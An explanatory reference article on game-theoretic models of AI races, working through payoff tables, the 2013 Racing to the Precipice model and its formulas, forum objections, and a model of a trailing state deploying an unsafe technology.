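# Why AI developers who believe in the danger may still race: what game-theoretic models show

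## The question and the game theory behind it

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to build a far more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Each competitor can usually go faster by spending less on safety, but a badly controlled system could harm everyone, including the winner. Many competitors say they believe this. The heads of several racing companies signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, yet their companies have kept racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to study why developers who believe in the danger may still race.

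Many people expect that developers who believe AI is dangerous cannot race, at least not for long. The finance researcher Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls it a "widely held intuition" that the prospect of a large enough disaster will hold a race back, and argues against it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, defend a version of this intuition for governments. They argue that informed, rational states prefer mutual restraint to a race, and that each will race only if it thinks the other will.

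Some formal models contradict this. In the first, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), every team knows how the chance of disaster grows as precautions shrink, and no team considers any outcome worse than a disaster, yet the teams still cut precautions. Other models with similar components give different results. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh study two profit-seeking firms that both lose all future profits in a disaster. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, while pacing, which means slowing down so that safety work can keep up, is the only stable outcome when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be stable.

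A catastrophe here is an AI disaster that harms both the winner and the loser of the race. The actors in these models respond to perceived risk, meaning how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much harm they think it would do. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to study when states would accept a moratorium. They also argue that states act on the danger they perceive, whatever the actual danger is.

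### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the options open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. Payoffs can reflect unselfish goals. A company that cares above all about human survival may still want to win the race if it thinks it would be the most careful developer.

When an outcome is uncertain, a player's expected payoff is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of the system, which would put human survival at stake. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead, and it judges the resulting Chinese military dominance to be as bad as loss of control.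 If either disaster scores −1 and every other outcome scores 0, building has an expected payoff of −0.1 and holding back has one of −0.2. A state that puts its own survival first will therefore build, despite the risk to everyone else.

The result depends heavily on how bad the rival's victory seems. Suppose China were certain to control its system, and the United States thought Chinese dominance only half as bad as a catastrophe. The expected loss from holding back would then be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the same as from racing. The 20% matters just as much, and it is a guess about what China will do, which depends on China's guess about the United States. Solving a problem of that kind requires a table of both sides' choices as well as probabilities.

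In the table below, two states, A and B, each choose to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. For now, only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best response is the option that gives A the highest payoff, given what B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is the best response in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy, and the same reasoning holds for B. So both race and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

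That outcome is a Nash equilibrium: a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, around 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who each do better by confessing. As *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player needs to know only its own payoffs. Trust doesn't help, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still does better by racing.

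The game changes if the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2 because each state fears what its own haste may cause. If B holds back, A now does better to hold back too, getting 3 instead of 2. If B races, A still does better to race, getting 1 instead of 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both Nash equilibria, and both states prefer mutual restraint. This is a coordination game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

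In a coordination game, what A should do depends on the probability *p* that A assigns to B holding back. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies the usual rule to AI companies, which is that a company should cooperate when cooperating has the higher expected payoff. With the numbers above, the expected payoff is 3*p* for holding back and 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) for racing, so A should hold back if *p* is above one half.

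Katzke and Futerman believe the threshold is much lower. In their table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. (The printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the last two numbers, but only this order fits their text.) By the same rule, a state should hold back if it sees at least an 11% chance that its rival will too. They conclude that treaty inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

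That conclusion depends on the payoff of 0 for holding back alone. Their argument assumes that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, which would leave a state that held back alone at its rival's mercy. If that payoff is −10 instead of 0, the threshold rises to about 58%. The worse a race would be, the more attractive restraint becomes, but a worse outcome for the loser also makes it riskier to hold back alone.

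### Who pays for a catastrophe

Changing only one number was a simplification, because a catastrophe would change several, depending on who bears the loss. A private loss falls on whoever took the risk, as when a company loses the money it invested in a failed product, while a shared loss falls on everyone, including those who took every precaution. The next table starts from the original prisoner's dilemma and subtracts the expected loss from a catastrophe, first treating it as private and then as shared. All the numbers are A's payoffs.

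| | No cost | Private cost of 2 | Shared cost of 2 | Shared cost of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 4 | 2 | 2 | −196 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 | 0 | −2 | −200 |
| Both race | 1 | −1 | −1 | −199 |

The private cost ends the race because A does better to hold back whatever B does, by 3 to 2 if B holds back and by 0 to −1 if B races. A shared cost of the same size produces only a coordination game, in which A holds back if B holds back and races if B races. Even if the shared cost is a hundred times larger, A still does better to race against a racing rival, getting −199 by racing and −200 by holding back. A bears the cost of the catastrophe either way, so racing keeps its original advantage of 1.

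*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries and assumes that if either accelerates, both suffer the full harm. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is defined there as an AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all economic and military tasks.) Fear of a shared harm can therefore keep a race from starting but fail to stop one that is already running. Tan's argument against the common intuition concerns a race already under way.

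Much depends on whether two racers are more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues assume that they are not, and list this assumption among their model's limitations. Suppose instead that one racer brings an expected shared cost of 2 and two racers bring 4. Against a racing rival, A now gets −2 by holding back and −3 by racing, and restraint is the best choice everywhere in the table. Whether enough fear can halt a race in progress therefore depends partly on how much safer the world becomes when one of two racers stops, which is an engineering question.

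### Believing, and knowing that others believe

So far both states have had the same fears, and each has known that the other shares them. Without that knowledge, the coordination game becomes fragile. The entry *Common Knowledge* (2001) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a class whose teacher is going to be late. Every student may know this while thinking that nobody else does. Once one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

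Fear of a catastrophe is not enough to prevent a race if only one side feels it, or if both do but hide it from each other. Suppose A fears a catastrophe, so that racing alone is worth only 2 to it, while B does not and still counts racing alone as worth 4. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, because racing gives it 1 and holding back gives it 0, although it would have held back against a rival as worried as itself. The result would be the same if B were just as worried but A did not realise it.

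Players who have common knowledge of the danger know which game they are in, but not which equilibrium they will reach. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a couple lose each other in a department store. Each should go wherever the other will go, which is wherever the other expects the first to go, and the regress stops only if it is common knowledge between them where they will meet. Two frightened states are in a similar position, except that one of them may lose its security if it guesses wrong. Rivals can learn what someone believes from a public signature, such as those under the 2023 statement, but not what the signer's laboratory will do next month. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues hope for cooperation between the United States and China on the condition that the two countries have ways to share information and check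 each other's conduct, even when both fear a catastrophe more than they want to be first.

### The quantities that differ between models

The models of AI races replace the invented numbers above with a few variables. One is how bad a catastrophe would be, usually measured against the value of winning safely. Another is enmity, which is how much an actor minds a rival's safe success. Armstrong and colleagues give a safe win the value 1, a catastrophe 0 and a rival's safe win 1 minus enmity. An actor with enmity 0 does not care who wins, and an actor with enmity 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. The difference in value between winning safely and losing safely therefore equals the enmity. Other researchers start from that difference and call it the winner's advantage. In most of these models the two terms play the same role in the equations, although "enmity" suggests hostility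 and "winner's advantage" suggests expected commercial gain.

The capability gap is the leader's advantage over the laggard before either cuts safety. Its effect depends on decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If a small lead decides the race, a laggard close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Models also differ in what the actors know about their own and their rivals' capabilities. This knowledge can affect the race in a different direction from knowledge of what rivals fear. The number of actors also matters, partly because an actor in a crowded field is unlikely to win and so risks less by making its own victory more dangerous.

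Many models replace the choice between racing and holding back with a choice of safety level, the share of full precautions an actor takes. This level often equals the probability that the actor's AI causes no catastrophe. Actors can then take partial precautions, so a race can be a gradual loss of caution without anyone deciding to be reckless.

### What a model can prove

Believing that a race may end in catastrophe does not by itself imply restraint, and a single consistent case of rational believers who race is enough to prove it. Adding a shared cost of 0.5, which both states fully understand, to the original table gives such a case. Racing alone is now worth 3.5, still more than the 3 for mutual restraint, and racing remains dominant. Both states therefore race and end with 0.5 each, though neither is mistaken about the danger or indifferent to it.

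The mathematics cannot settle whether OpenAI, Anthropic or the Chinese government is in that game. Roussel and colleagues' framework identifies which outcomes are stable given the players' incentives, and they make no claim about what a rival will actually do. Players departed from the equilibrium in the very first experiment with the prisoner's dilemma. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into the constant defection that the theory gives as the equilibrium. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single one, and that the result did not show defection to be irrational when people play only once. He was right, but the exchange also shows how much the conclusions depend on choosing the correct game.

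*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* acknowledges several simplifications of this sort. Real companies cooperate by degrees, may neglect safety without deciding to, and cannot always tell whether a rival is keeping its word. The paper also notes that single-round games probably make matters look worse than they are, since rivals who meet repeatedly can build trust and punish betrayal. Abraham and colleagues give a reason not to rely too heavily on this. In their model, AGI arrives once and ends the game, so the most important betrayal may be one that nobody can punish.

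## The 2013 Oxford model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice* in 2013 through the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Their model calculates how much safety well-informed teams give up, and what makes them give up more. Researchers still use it as a starting point. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites it for showing how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's reasons to be safe.

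### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is roughly how fast it could get there if it took no precautions. Each team's capability is random, independent of the others', and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu). Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).

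A team's score is its capability minus its safety, *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Safety ranges from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 scores 0.4, so it loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.1, which scores 0.5.

Once a team wins, only its safety level matters. With probability *s* the winner's AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − *s* it causes a catastrophe for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a catastrophe, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which teams would prefer a catastrophe to a rival's safe win.

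Every team knows these odds exactly, for its own AI and for its rivals', so nobody is overconfident or in denial. Teams may be unsure only about capability. In the model's three versions, they know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

The number µ measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 1, this equals the gap in capability between the weakest and strongest possible teams, so the weakest team can match the strongest, fully careful team by abandoning safety. If µ is 10, abandoning safety closes only a tenth of the gap. The team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead.

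### When no team knows any capability

Armstrong and colleagues thought the case in which teams do not know their own capability was close to the state of AI research in 2013. Organisations knew what money and people they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Since all the teams are in the same position, the natural equilibrium is one where they all choose the same safety level. To find it, suppose one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

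The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, because it changes the result only if the best rival was ahead by less than ε. Winning is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es* more than losing. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε*es*/µ.

The team also has an expected loss of ε/*n*. It had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now faces an extra probability ε of a catastrophe that would destroy a prize worth 1.

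As long as the gain is larger than the loss, the team keeps cutting. It stops where the two are equal:

*s* = µ/(*en*), or 1 if µ is at least *en*.

The probability of catastrophe is 1 minus the winning team's safety level. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, each team takes half of full precautions, so the race has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe.

The race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, except that each team chooses a level of precaution instead of one of two options. Suppose both teams begin with full precautions. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 0.5. Team A's best response is to cut its precautions to 82%, which raises its expected payoff to 0.54. Team B's best response to that is 70%, A's next is 62%, B's is 57%, and so on down towards 50%, where neither gains from another cut. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium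 in roughly this way, each making small cuts in response to the others. At equilibrium, each team still has an even chance of winning, but half of all wins are catastrophes, so each team expects 0.25 instead of 0.5.

### When each team knows only its own

When each team knows its own capability, *x*, but only the range of its rivals' capabilities, its safety level can depend on *x*. Armstrong and colleagues assume that more capable teams still end up with higher scores, since otherwise a team could improve its chances by giving up some capability. The most capable team therefore always wins.

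A team with capability *x* has a probability of (*x*/µ)^(*n* − 1) of being the most capable, because each of its *n* − 1 rivals has an *x*/µ chance of being weaker. The added risk from cutting safety by ε lowers the team's expected payoff by ε times this probability.

The gain is again *es* times the increase in the chance of winning. Strong teams spend part of their extra capability on safety, so scores rise more slowly than capabilities. If each extra unit of capability adds only half a unit of score, cutting safety by ε overtakes every rival up to 2ε more capable. In general, it overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − *s*′) more capable, where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The chance that the strongest rival lies in that narrow band is (*n* − 1)*x*^(*n* − 2)/µ^(*n* − 1) times its width.

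Setting the gain equal to the loss and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves *e*(*n* − 1)*s* = *x*(1 − *s*′). A safety level that rises in a straight line with capability solves this equation:

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or 1 if *x* is at least *en* − *e* + 1.

With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team takes precautions equal to half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 takes 20% of full precautions, and only a team with a capability of 2 or more takes them all. The weakest teams take the fewest precautions because they will probably lose, in which case their precautions won't matter. Taking fewer could still put them ahead of a slightly more capable rival.

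The risk of catastrophe depends on how capable the winner is likely to be. The best of *n* random capabilities averages *n*µ/(*n* + 1), so if µ is no greater than *en* − *e* + 1, the risk is

1 − *n*µ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)].

For larger µ, some winners are strong enough to take full precautions, and the risk is (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/[(*n* + 1)µ^*n*].

### When all capabilities are public

If every team can see every team's capability, only the top two teams matter. Let Δ (delta) be the leader's lead over the second team. The leader wants to take as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it.

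Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the enmity 0.5. If the leader takes 80% of full precautions, the second team can win by taking just under 50%, which is worth about 0.5 to it. Losing is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it overtakes. If the leader takes 60%, the second team would have to go below 30% to win, which is worth at most 0.3, and losing is also worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. It no longer gains by overtaking. In general, the second team stays put when *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. The highest level the leader can afford is therefore

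*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead is at least *e*.

The leader's caution therefore depends on the size of its lead rather than on its capability, so two evenly matched teams are as dangerous when both are highly capable as when both are weak.

The gap between the top two teams averages µ/(*n* + 1), so the risk is 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] when µ is no greater than *e*. When µ is larger, some leads exceed *e*, and the part of a lead beyond *e* adds no safety. The risk is then higher than that formula gives by (µ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/[*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*].

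When enmity is below 1, the second team could bluff by taking even fewer precautions than this, forcing the leader to cut its own further to stay ahead. That is also a Nash equilibrium, and in it the leader's safety can fall as low as Δ. But the second team would regret the bluff if it ever won, so it is reasonable to ignore this equilibrium, as the formula does. Even so, the public-information figures for low enmity are the best case.

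### What raises the risk

The table gives the probability of catastrophe for two teams under each version.

| | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Raising µ always makes the race safer, because teams gain less by skimping on safety. When µ is close to 0, capability hardly matters and the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change µ much, since it depends largely on the technology. Their best suggestion is to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks adds little speed.

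Lower enmity also makes the race safer in all three versions, because losing is less bad. The 2013 paper suggests building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, analyse another method, in which each company promises to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The loser then loses less, which changes the equations exactly as if enmity had fallen. If companies value the donations as highly as their own profits, a pledge of half the windfall lowers an enmity of 1 to 0.5, which takes the race from the first row of the table to the third. If they regard the donations as 40% as bad as a catastrophe, the same pledge lowers enmity only to about 0.63. Bova and colleagues design the clause to take effect only if every competitor signs, and find that companies have most to gain from signing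 when the race is most dangerous.

Lowering enmity does not remove the risk when each team knows only its own capability. As enmity falls towards 0, the formula for safety approaches *s* = *x* rather than 1. Two teams that hardly mind losing, with µ = 1, still run a risk of about 33%. This happens because their scores bunch together. If every team spends nearly all its capability on safety, every score is close to 0, and even the smallest cut in safety moves a team ahead of many rivals. The cut adds so little risk that it is worth making even when winning brings only a small benefit.

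More teams usually mean more danger. When no team knows any team's capability, not even its own, each extra team lowers a team's chance of winning. Its precautions are then less likely to matter, while the gain from cutting them stays the same. In the first row of the table, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80%. When all capabilities are public, extra teams make it more likely that one is close behind the leader.

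Adding teams can lower the risk only in the version where each team knows just its own capability. In that version, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that all of them are weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two. This happens only when µ is high, and the risk is already small then. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow forgot each other's capabilities.

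The model's most surprising result is that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak becomes reckless, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to be reckless too. Teams that know nothing behave like average teams. Whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on the race. At an enmity of 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% when teams know only their own capability and 9.7% when everything is public, because a public race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are closely matched, while a private one is dangerous only if every team is weak.

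The third row of the table reverses this order. With an enmity of 0.5, the second team gives up whenever the lead is 0.5 or more, which happens in a quarter of races, and the leader then takes full precautions. If the leader could see only its own capability, it would not know that it could safely do this. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend sharing information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and secrecy otherwise, though they note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Later research, including *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, finds that disclosure has two opposing effects when a small lead no longer guarantees victory.

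All of this concerns knowledge of capability. Nothing in the model suggests that teams would be safer if they knew less about the danger.

### If a catastrophe is worse than defeat

At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. Few people would describe themselves that way, and somebody who signs a statement about extinction presumably thinks it much worse than coming second. The result may therefore depend partly on giving a catastrophe a payoff of 0. The extension below is this reference's own, not part of *Racing to the Precipice*. Roussel and colleagues have since built a full model in which a catastrophe can be worse than defeat.

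Let a catastrophe be worth −*C* instead of 0, and leave the other payoffs alone. In the version where no team knows any capability, a cut of ε in safety now costs the team (1 + *C*)ε if it wins, because the catastrophe destroys the prize and adds a loss of *C*. The gain from winning instead of losing is still *es*, since a catastrophe hurts a team equally whoever causes it. Balancing the two gives

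*s* = µ(1 + *C*)/(*en*), or 1 if this is more than 1.

Safety rises in direct proportion to the teams' fear of catastrophe. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, a *C* of 1 is enough to make both teams take full precautions. Smaller values of µ require more fear, with *C* needing to be 19 at µ = 0.1 and 199 at µ = 0.01. At µ = 0 no amount is enough, because all teams are equally capable. The smallest cut in precautions then wins the race outright, and a team that refuses to make it is still exposed to the catastrophe.

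The 2013 model does allow for severe catastrophes. If a team's payoff is 1 for winning, 1 − *e* when another team wins safely and −*C* for a catastrophe, then adding *C* to every payoff and dividing by 1 + *C* changes nobody's decisions. The payoffs become 1, 1 − *e*/(1 + *C*) and 0, which is the original model with enmity reduced from *e* to *e*/(1 + *C*). A team that considers extinction ten times as bad as losing, with both compared to winning, has an enmity of 0.1.

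This also means the formulas for the other two versions carry over. The next table gives the risk for two teams with an original enmity of 1. A *C* of 9 makes a catastrophe ten times as bad as losing, and a *C* of 99 makes it a hundred times as bad.

| | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, *C* = 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, *C* = 9 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
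| µ = 1, *C* = 99 | 0% | 34% | 1% |
| µ = 0.1, *C* = 0 | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| µ = 0.1, *C* = 9 | 50% | 94% | 67% |
| µ = 0.1, *C* = 99 | 0% | 93% | 10% |

Fear of catastrophe works well in the outer columns but badly in the middle one, where teams know only their own capability. There, no level of fear raises a team's precautions above its capability, *x*. A team with capability 0.5 takes at most 50% of full precautions, even if it thinks a catastrophe would be a million times worse than losing.

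A team with almost no capability will almost certainly lose, so it has little to lose by dropping its precautions, and it drops them. A slightly stronger team would take full precautions if it could be sure of beating the weakest one, but taking them would let the more reckless team win. It therefore takes only as many precautions as it can while staying ahead. The next team up faces the same problem, and so on to the top. Each team's fear of a catastrophe is partly a fear of what a less careful team would do if it won, which gives it a reason to stay ahead.

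I would not lean hard on the exact limit, because it depends on the rule that the smallest lead always wins.

In the model, the team with the highest score always wins, so a team can easily overtake rivals whose scores are close to its own. If luck mattered more, teams that fear a disaster would probably have more room to be careful.

### Objections on LessWrong

Readers of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, have debated the model several times, and some object to its assumption that teams understand the danger. In *A model of AI development*, the thread posted when the paper came out in 2013, one commenter worried that companies would not know which precautions they needed. A company might let its researchers work without safeguards while assuring them that a separate team with remote kill switches had the risk under control. If the commenter is right, the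 model is too optimistic, because a team that overrates its precautions is more dangerous than it is in the model.

Others thought the model too pessimistic because it treats safety only as something that slows development. A commenter in the same thread pointed out that accidents and privacy breaches ruin reputations, and complained that a modeller who includes competitive pressures but leaves out cooperative ones can get any result he likes. Another replied that companies and governments can protect their reputations by hiding the facts, as the Soviet Union tried to do after Chernobyl.

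The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a more careful version of the complaint in *Superintelligence 28*, a 2015 session of a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which describes the same race. He doubted that safety and capability trade off as neatly as the model requires. Customers may reward careful companies, many researchers care about safety for its own sake, and AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful at all. He thought the model was too simple to fit reality well and valued it mainly for probing assumptions and prompting richer models. One participant replied that the cases to worry about are those where these incentives are missing. That reply seems fair, because customers can notice a chatbot that leaks their data but are badly placed to judge whether a laboratory could control a system far more capable than its staff.

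The model also leaves out time, so teams choose a safety level once and keep it until one of them wins. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a 2017 thread, objected that a laboratory's leaders might spend far more on safety once they came to believe that their current work was dangerous. The commenter therefore doubted that teams become more reckless when they learn their own capability, but did not doubt the result about rivals' capabilities. Someone else noted that AI companies are not only racing to a finish line, because having the best system along the way is already worth a lot.

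One reader, commenting in 2013, was reminded of the Diamond–Dybvig model of bank runs, in which depositors may all leave their money in the bank or all rush to withdraw it. The reader imagined a similar model of AI, in which every team may be careful or every team may rush, and wondered whether any realistic model would behave that way. Fudenberg and Koh's model does, at intermediate levels of risk.

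The zeros in the no-information version are exact, given the model's rules, although a 2013 commenter suspected that they were an artefact of a first-order approximation. They come from the assumption that full precautions remove all risk. If even the most careful team might fail, each 0% means "no more than the unavoidable minimum".

One reader of the paper was glad to have something to cite when people complained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, was too secretive. Another reasoned that if fewer teams and less enmity are both good, people should hope for a monopoly rich enough to buy up its rivals.

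Armstrong and colleagues have added little to the discussion. In the 2016 journal version, they wrote that the results would point towards safer development if they persisted in more realistic models. In the 2017 thread, a commenter asked Armstrong what he thought of some proposed variants, one of which added a government regulator. Armstrong asked for links, and the commenter supplied one, warning that the ideas were not yet developed in detail. The exchange ended there.

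## A trailing state and an unsafe technology

Real developers can wait, an option the 2013 model leaves out. A state that does not yet understand a technology can do more research and deploy it later at less risk, as long as no rival deploys first. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this choice for two states. The technology could be any powerful new weapon or military use of AI.

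### How the model works

Each state has a knowledge level, *K*, from 1 to 3. In the case most relevant here, the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. In each period, both states see both levels and then simultaneously choose which version of the technology to deploy. The version's capability, *C*, can range from 0, which means waiting, to the state's own *K*.

A deployment can win the race, cause a catastrophe or achieve nothing. The state with the more capable version goes first. If the two versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides the order. If the first attempt achieves nothing, the other state's attempt follows. If the race is still open after that, each state has a probability α (alpha) of moving up a level.

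The probability that a deployment causes a catastrophe depends on how close the state goes to the limit of what it understands. It is δ₀ at the limit (*C* = *K*) and a smaller δ₁ one level below. The probability that an attempt achieves nothing is σ₁ for a version of capability 1 and a lower σ₂ for capability 2. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without risk. The laggard, at level 1, can deploy only capability 1, at risk δ₀. The leader, at level 2, can deploy capability 1 at risk δ₁ or capability 2 at risk δ₀.

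The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is again enmity. If there is a catastrophe, both get −1, whoever caused it. These are the 2013 payoffs shifted down by 1. Since *e* is below 1, both states consider a catastrophe worse than defeat. The game can have several equilibria, and Stafford and colleagues report the one with the least risk, so their results are best cases.

### When the laggard gambles

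One of the paper's illustrations uses δ₀ = 0.11, δ₁ = 0.01, σ₂ = 0.75 and α = 0.01. The example here uses those values with σ₁ = 0.86. The figures below follow from the paper's rules but do not appear in the paper.

Each attempt by the laggard has a 3% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe and an 86% chance of achieving nothing. Of the attempts that end the race, 11 in 14 cause a catastrophe, so such an attempt is worth about −0.79 to the laggard.

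If the enmity is 0.5, waiting is worth −0.52 to the laggard. It will probably lose, but losing is bearable, so it waits. The leader deploys its safer version, and the total risk of catastrophe over the whole race is about 7%. If the enmity is 0.9, waiting is worth −0.88, so the laggard gambles, and the total risk rises to about 41%. The laggard switches from waiting to gambling at an enmity of about 0.79.

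A weaker laggard, with σ₁ = 0.88, instead waits even at an enmity of 0.9. Each of its attempts has only a 1% chance of winning, and 11 of every 12 decisive attempts end in catastrophe.

In general, the laggard gambles when the loss from waiting exceeds δ₀/(1 − σ₁), the share of its decisive attempts that end in catastrophe. When research is slow, the loss from waiting is roughly *e*, so the laggard gambles if *e*(1 − σ₁) exceeds roughly δ₀. Stafford and colleagues call 1 − σ₁ "low-tech performance". Higher low-tech performance can make up for less enmity, but only to a point, because a laggard with too little of either will always wait.

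If the laggard catches up, it can and does use the safer version too. This cuts the total risk from 41% to 7% at an enmity of 0.9, but makes almost no difference at 0.5, because there the laggard was already waiting. The paper's main result describes this pattern with a threshold, τ (tau), which is about 0.11 in the example.

| *e*(1 − σ₁) | Laggard one level behind | Effect of catching up on total risk |
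|---|---|---|
| 2δ₁ or less | Waits, and so does the leader | None, since the risk is zero |
| Between 2δ₁ and τ | Waits | Raises it |
| Above τ | Gambles | Lowers it |

Stafford and colleagues prove this for a low δ₁, an intermediate δ₀ and research that is either slow enough or fast enough. Their calculations suggest that, at high enmity and low-tech performance, a close race is also safer for many other parameter values. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports consistent laboratory evidence that participants who fell behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

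In the top row of the table, shared fear of a catastrophe can prevent one. Two tied states that both wait have an even chance of mastering the technology first, so each has an expected loss of *e*/2. A decisive attempt with the safer version has an expected loss of δ₁/(1 − σ₁). Both wait if *e*/2 is smaller, which gives the condition in the table. In the example, the condition holds when enmity is one seventh or less, meaning that both states consider a catastrophe at least seven times as bad as losing. They can then both wait until one of them has mastered the technology, and no catastrophe occurs.

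### Whether the leader's caution helps

The leader's caution lowers the total risk if the laggard is waiting but can raise it if the laggard is gambling. The next table gives the total risk in the same example for each action the leader might take while ahead.

| Leader deploys | Laggard waits | Laggard gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 70% |
| Its safer version | 7% | 41% |
| Its most capable version | 42% | 52% |

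Against a laggard that gambles, holding back is the leader's most dangerous choice, because it gives the laggard more attempts, each with an 11% chance of catastrophe. If the leader deploys its safer version, it may win before the next attempt. It would win slightly more often with its most capable version, but that would add too much risk. The leader's best response is therefore to deploy the safer version, which in this example is also best for everyone else.

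The 70% figure is based on the laggard gambling whatever the leader does. If the laggard were sure that the leader would hold back until one of them caught up or mastered the technology, its expected loss from waiting would be only 0.69, even at an enmity of 0.9. It would then wait too, and the total risk would fall to 3%. But the laggard has no reason to be sure, because once it is waiting, the leader can cut its own expected loss from 0.24 to 0.09 by deploying its safer version. Caution fails here because the leader cannot commit to it, even though both states fully understand the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar obstacle between companies, where a leader that lets its rival catch up benefits only if the rival then slows down as well.

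The timing of the leader's caution also matters. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, simulates a follower six months behind that races at full speed whatever the leader does. The risk of catastrophe is 80% if both race. It falls to 29% if the leader pauses for a year and puts its research effort into safety, but rises to 97% if the leader obeys a monthly ceiling on risk. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up. The numbers are illustrative and assume that the danger ends as soon as either country finishes. If the follower carries on to the end, the year's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

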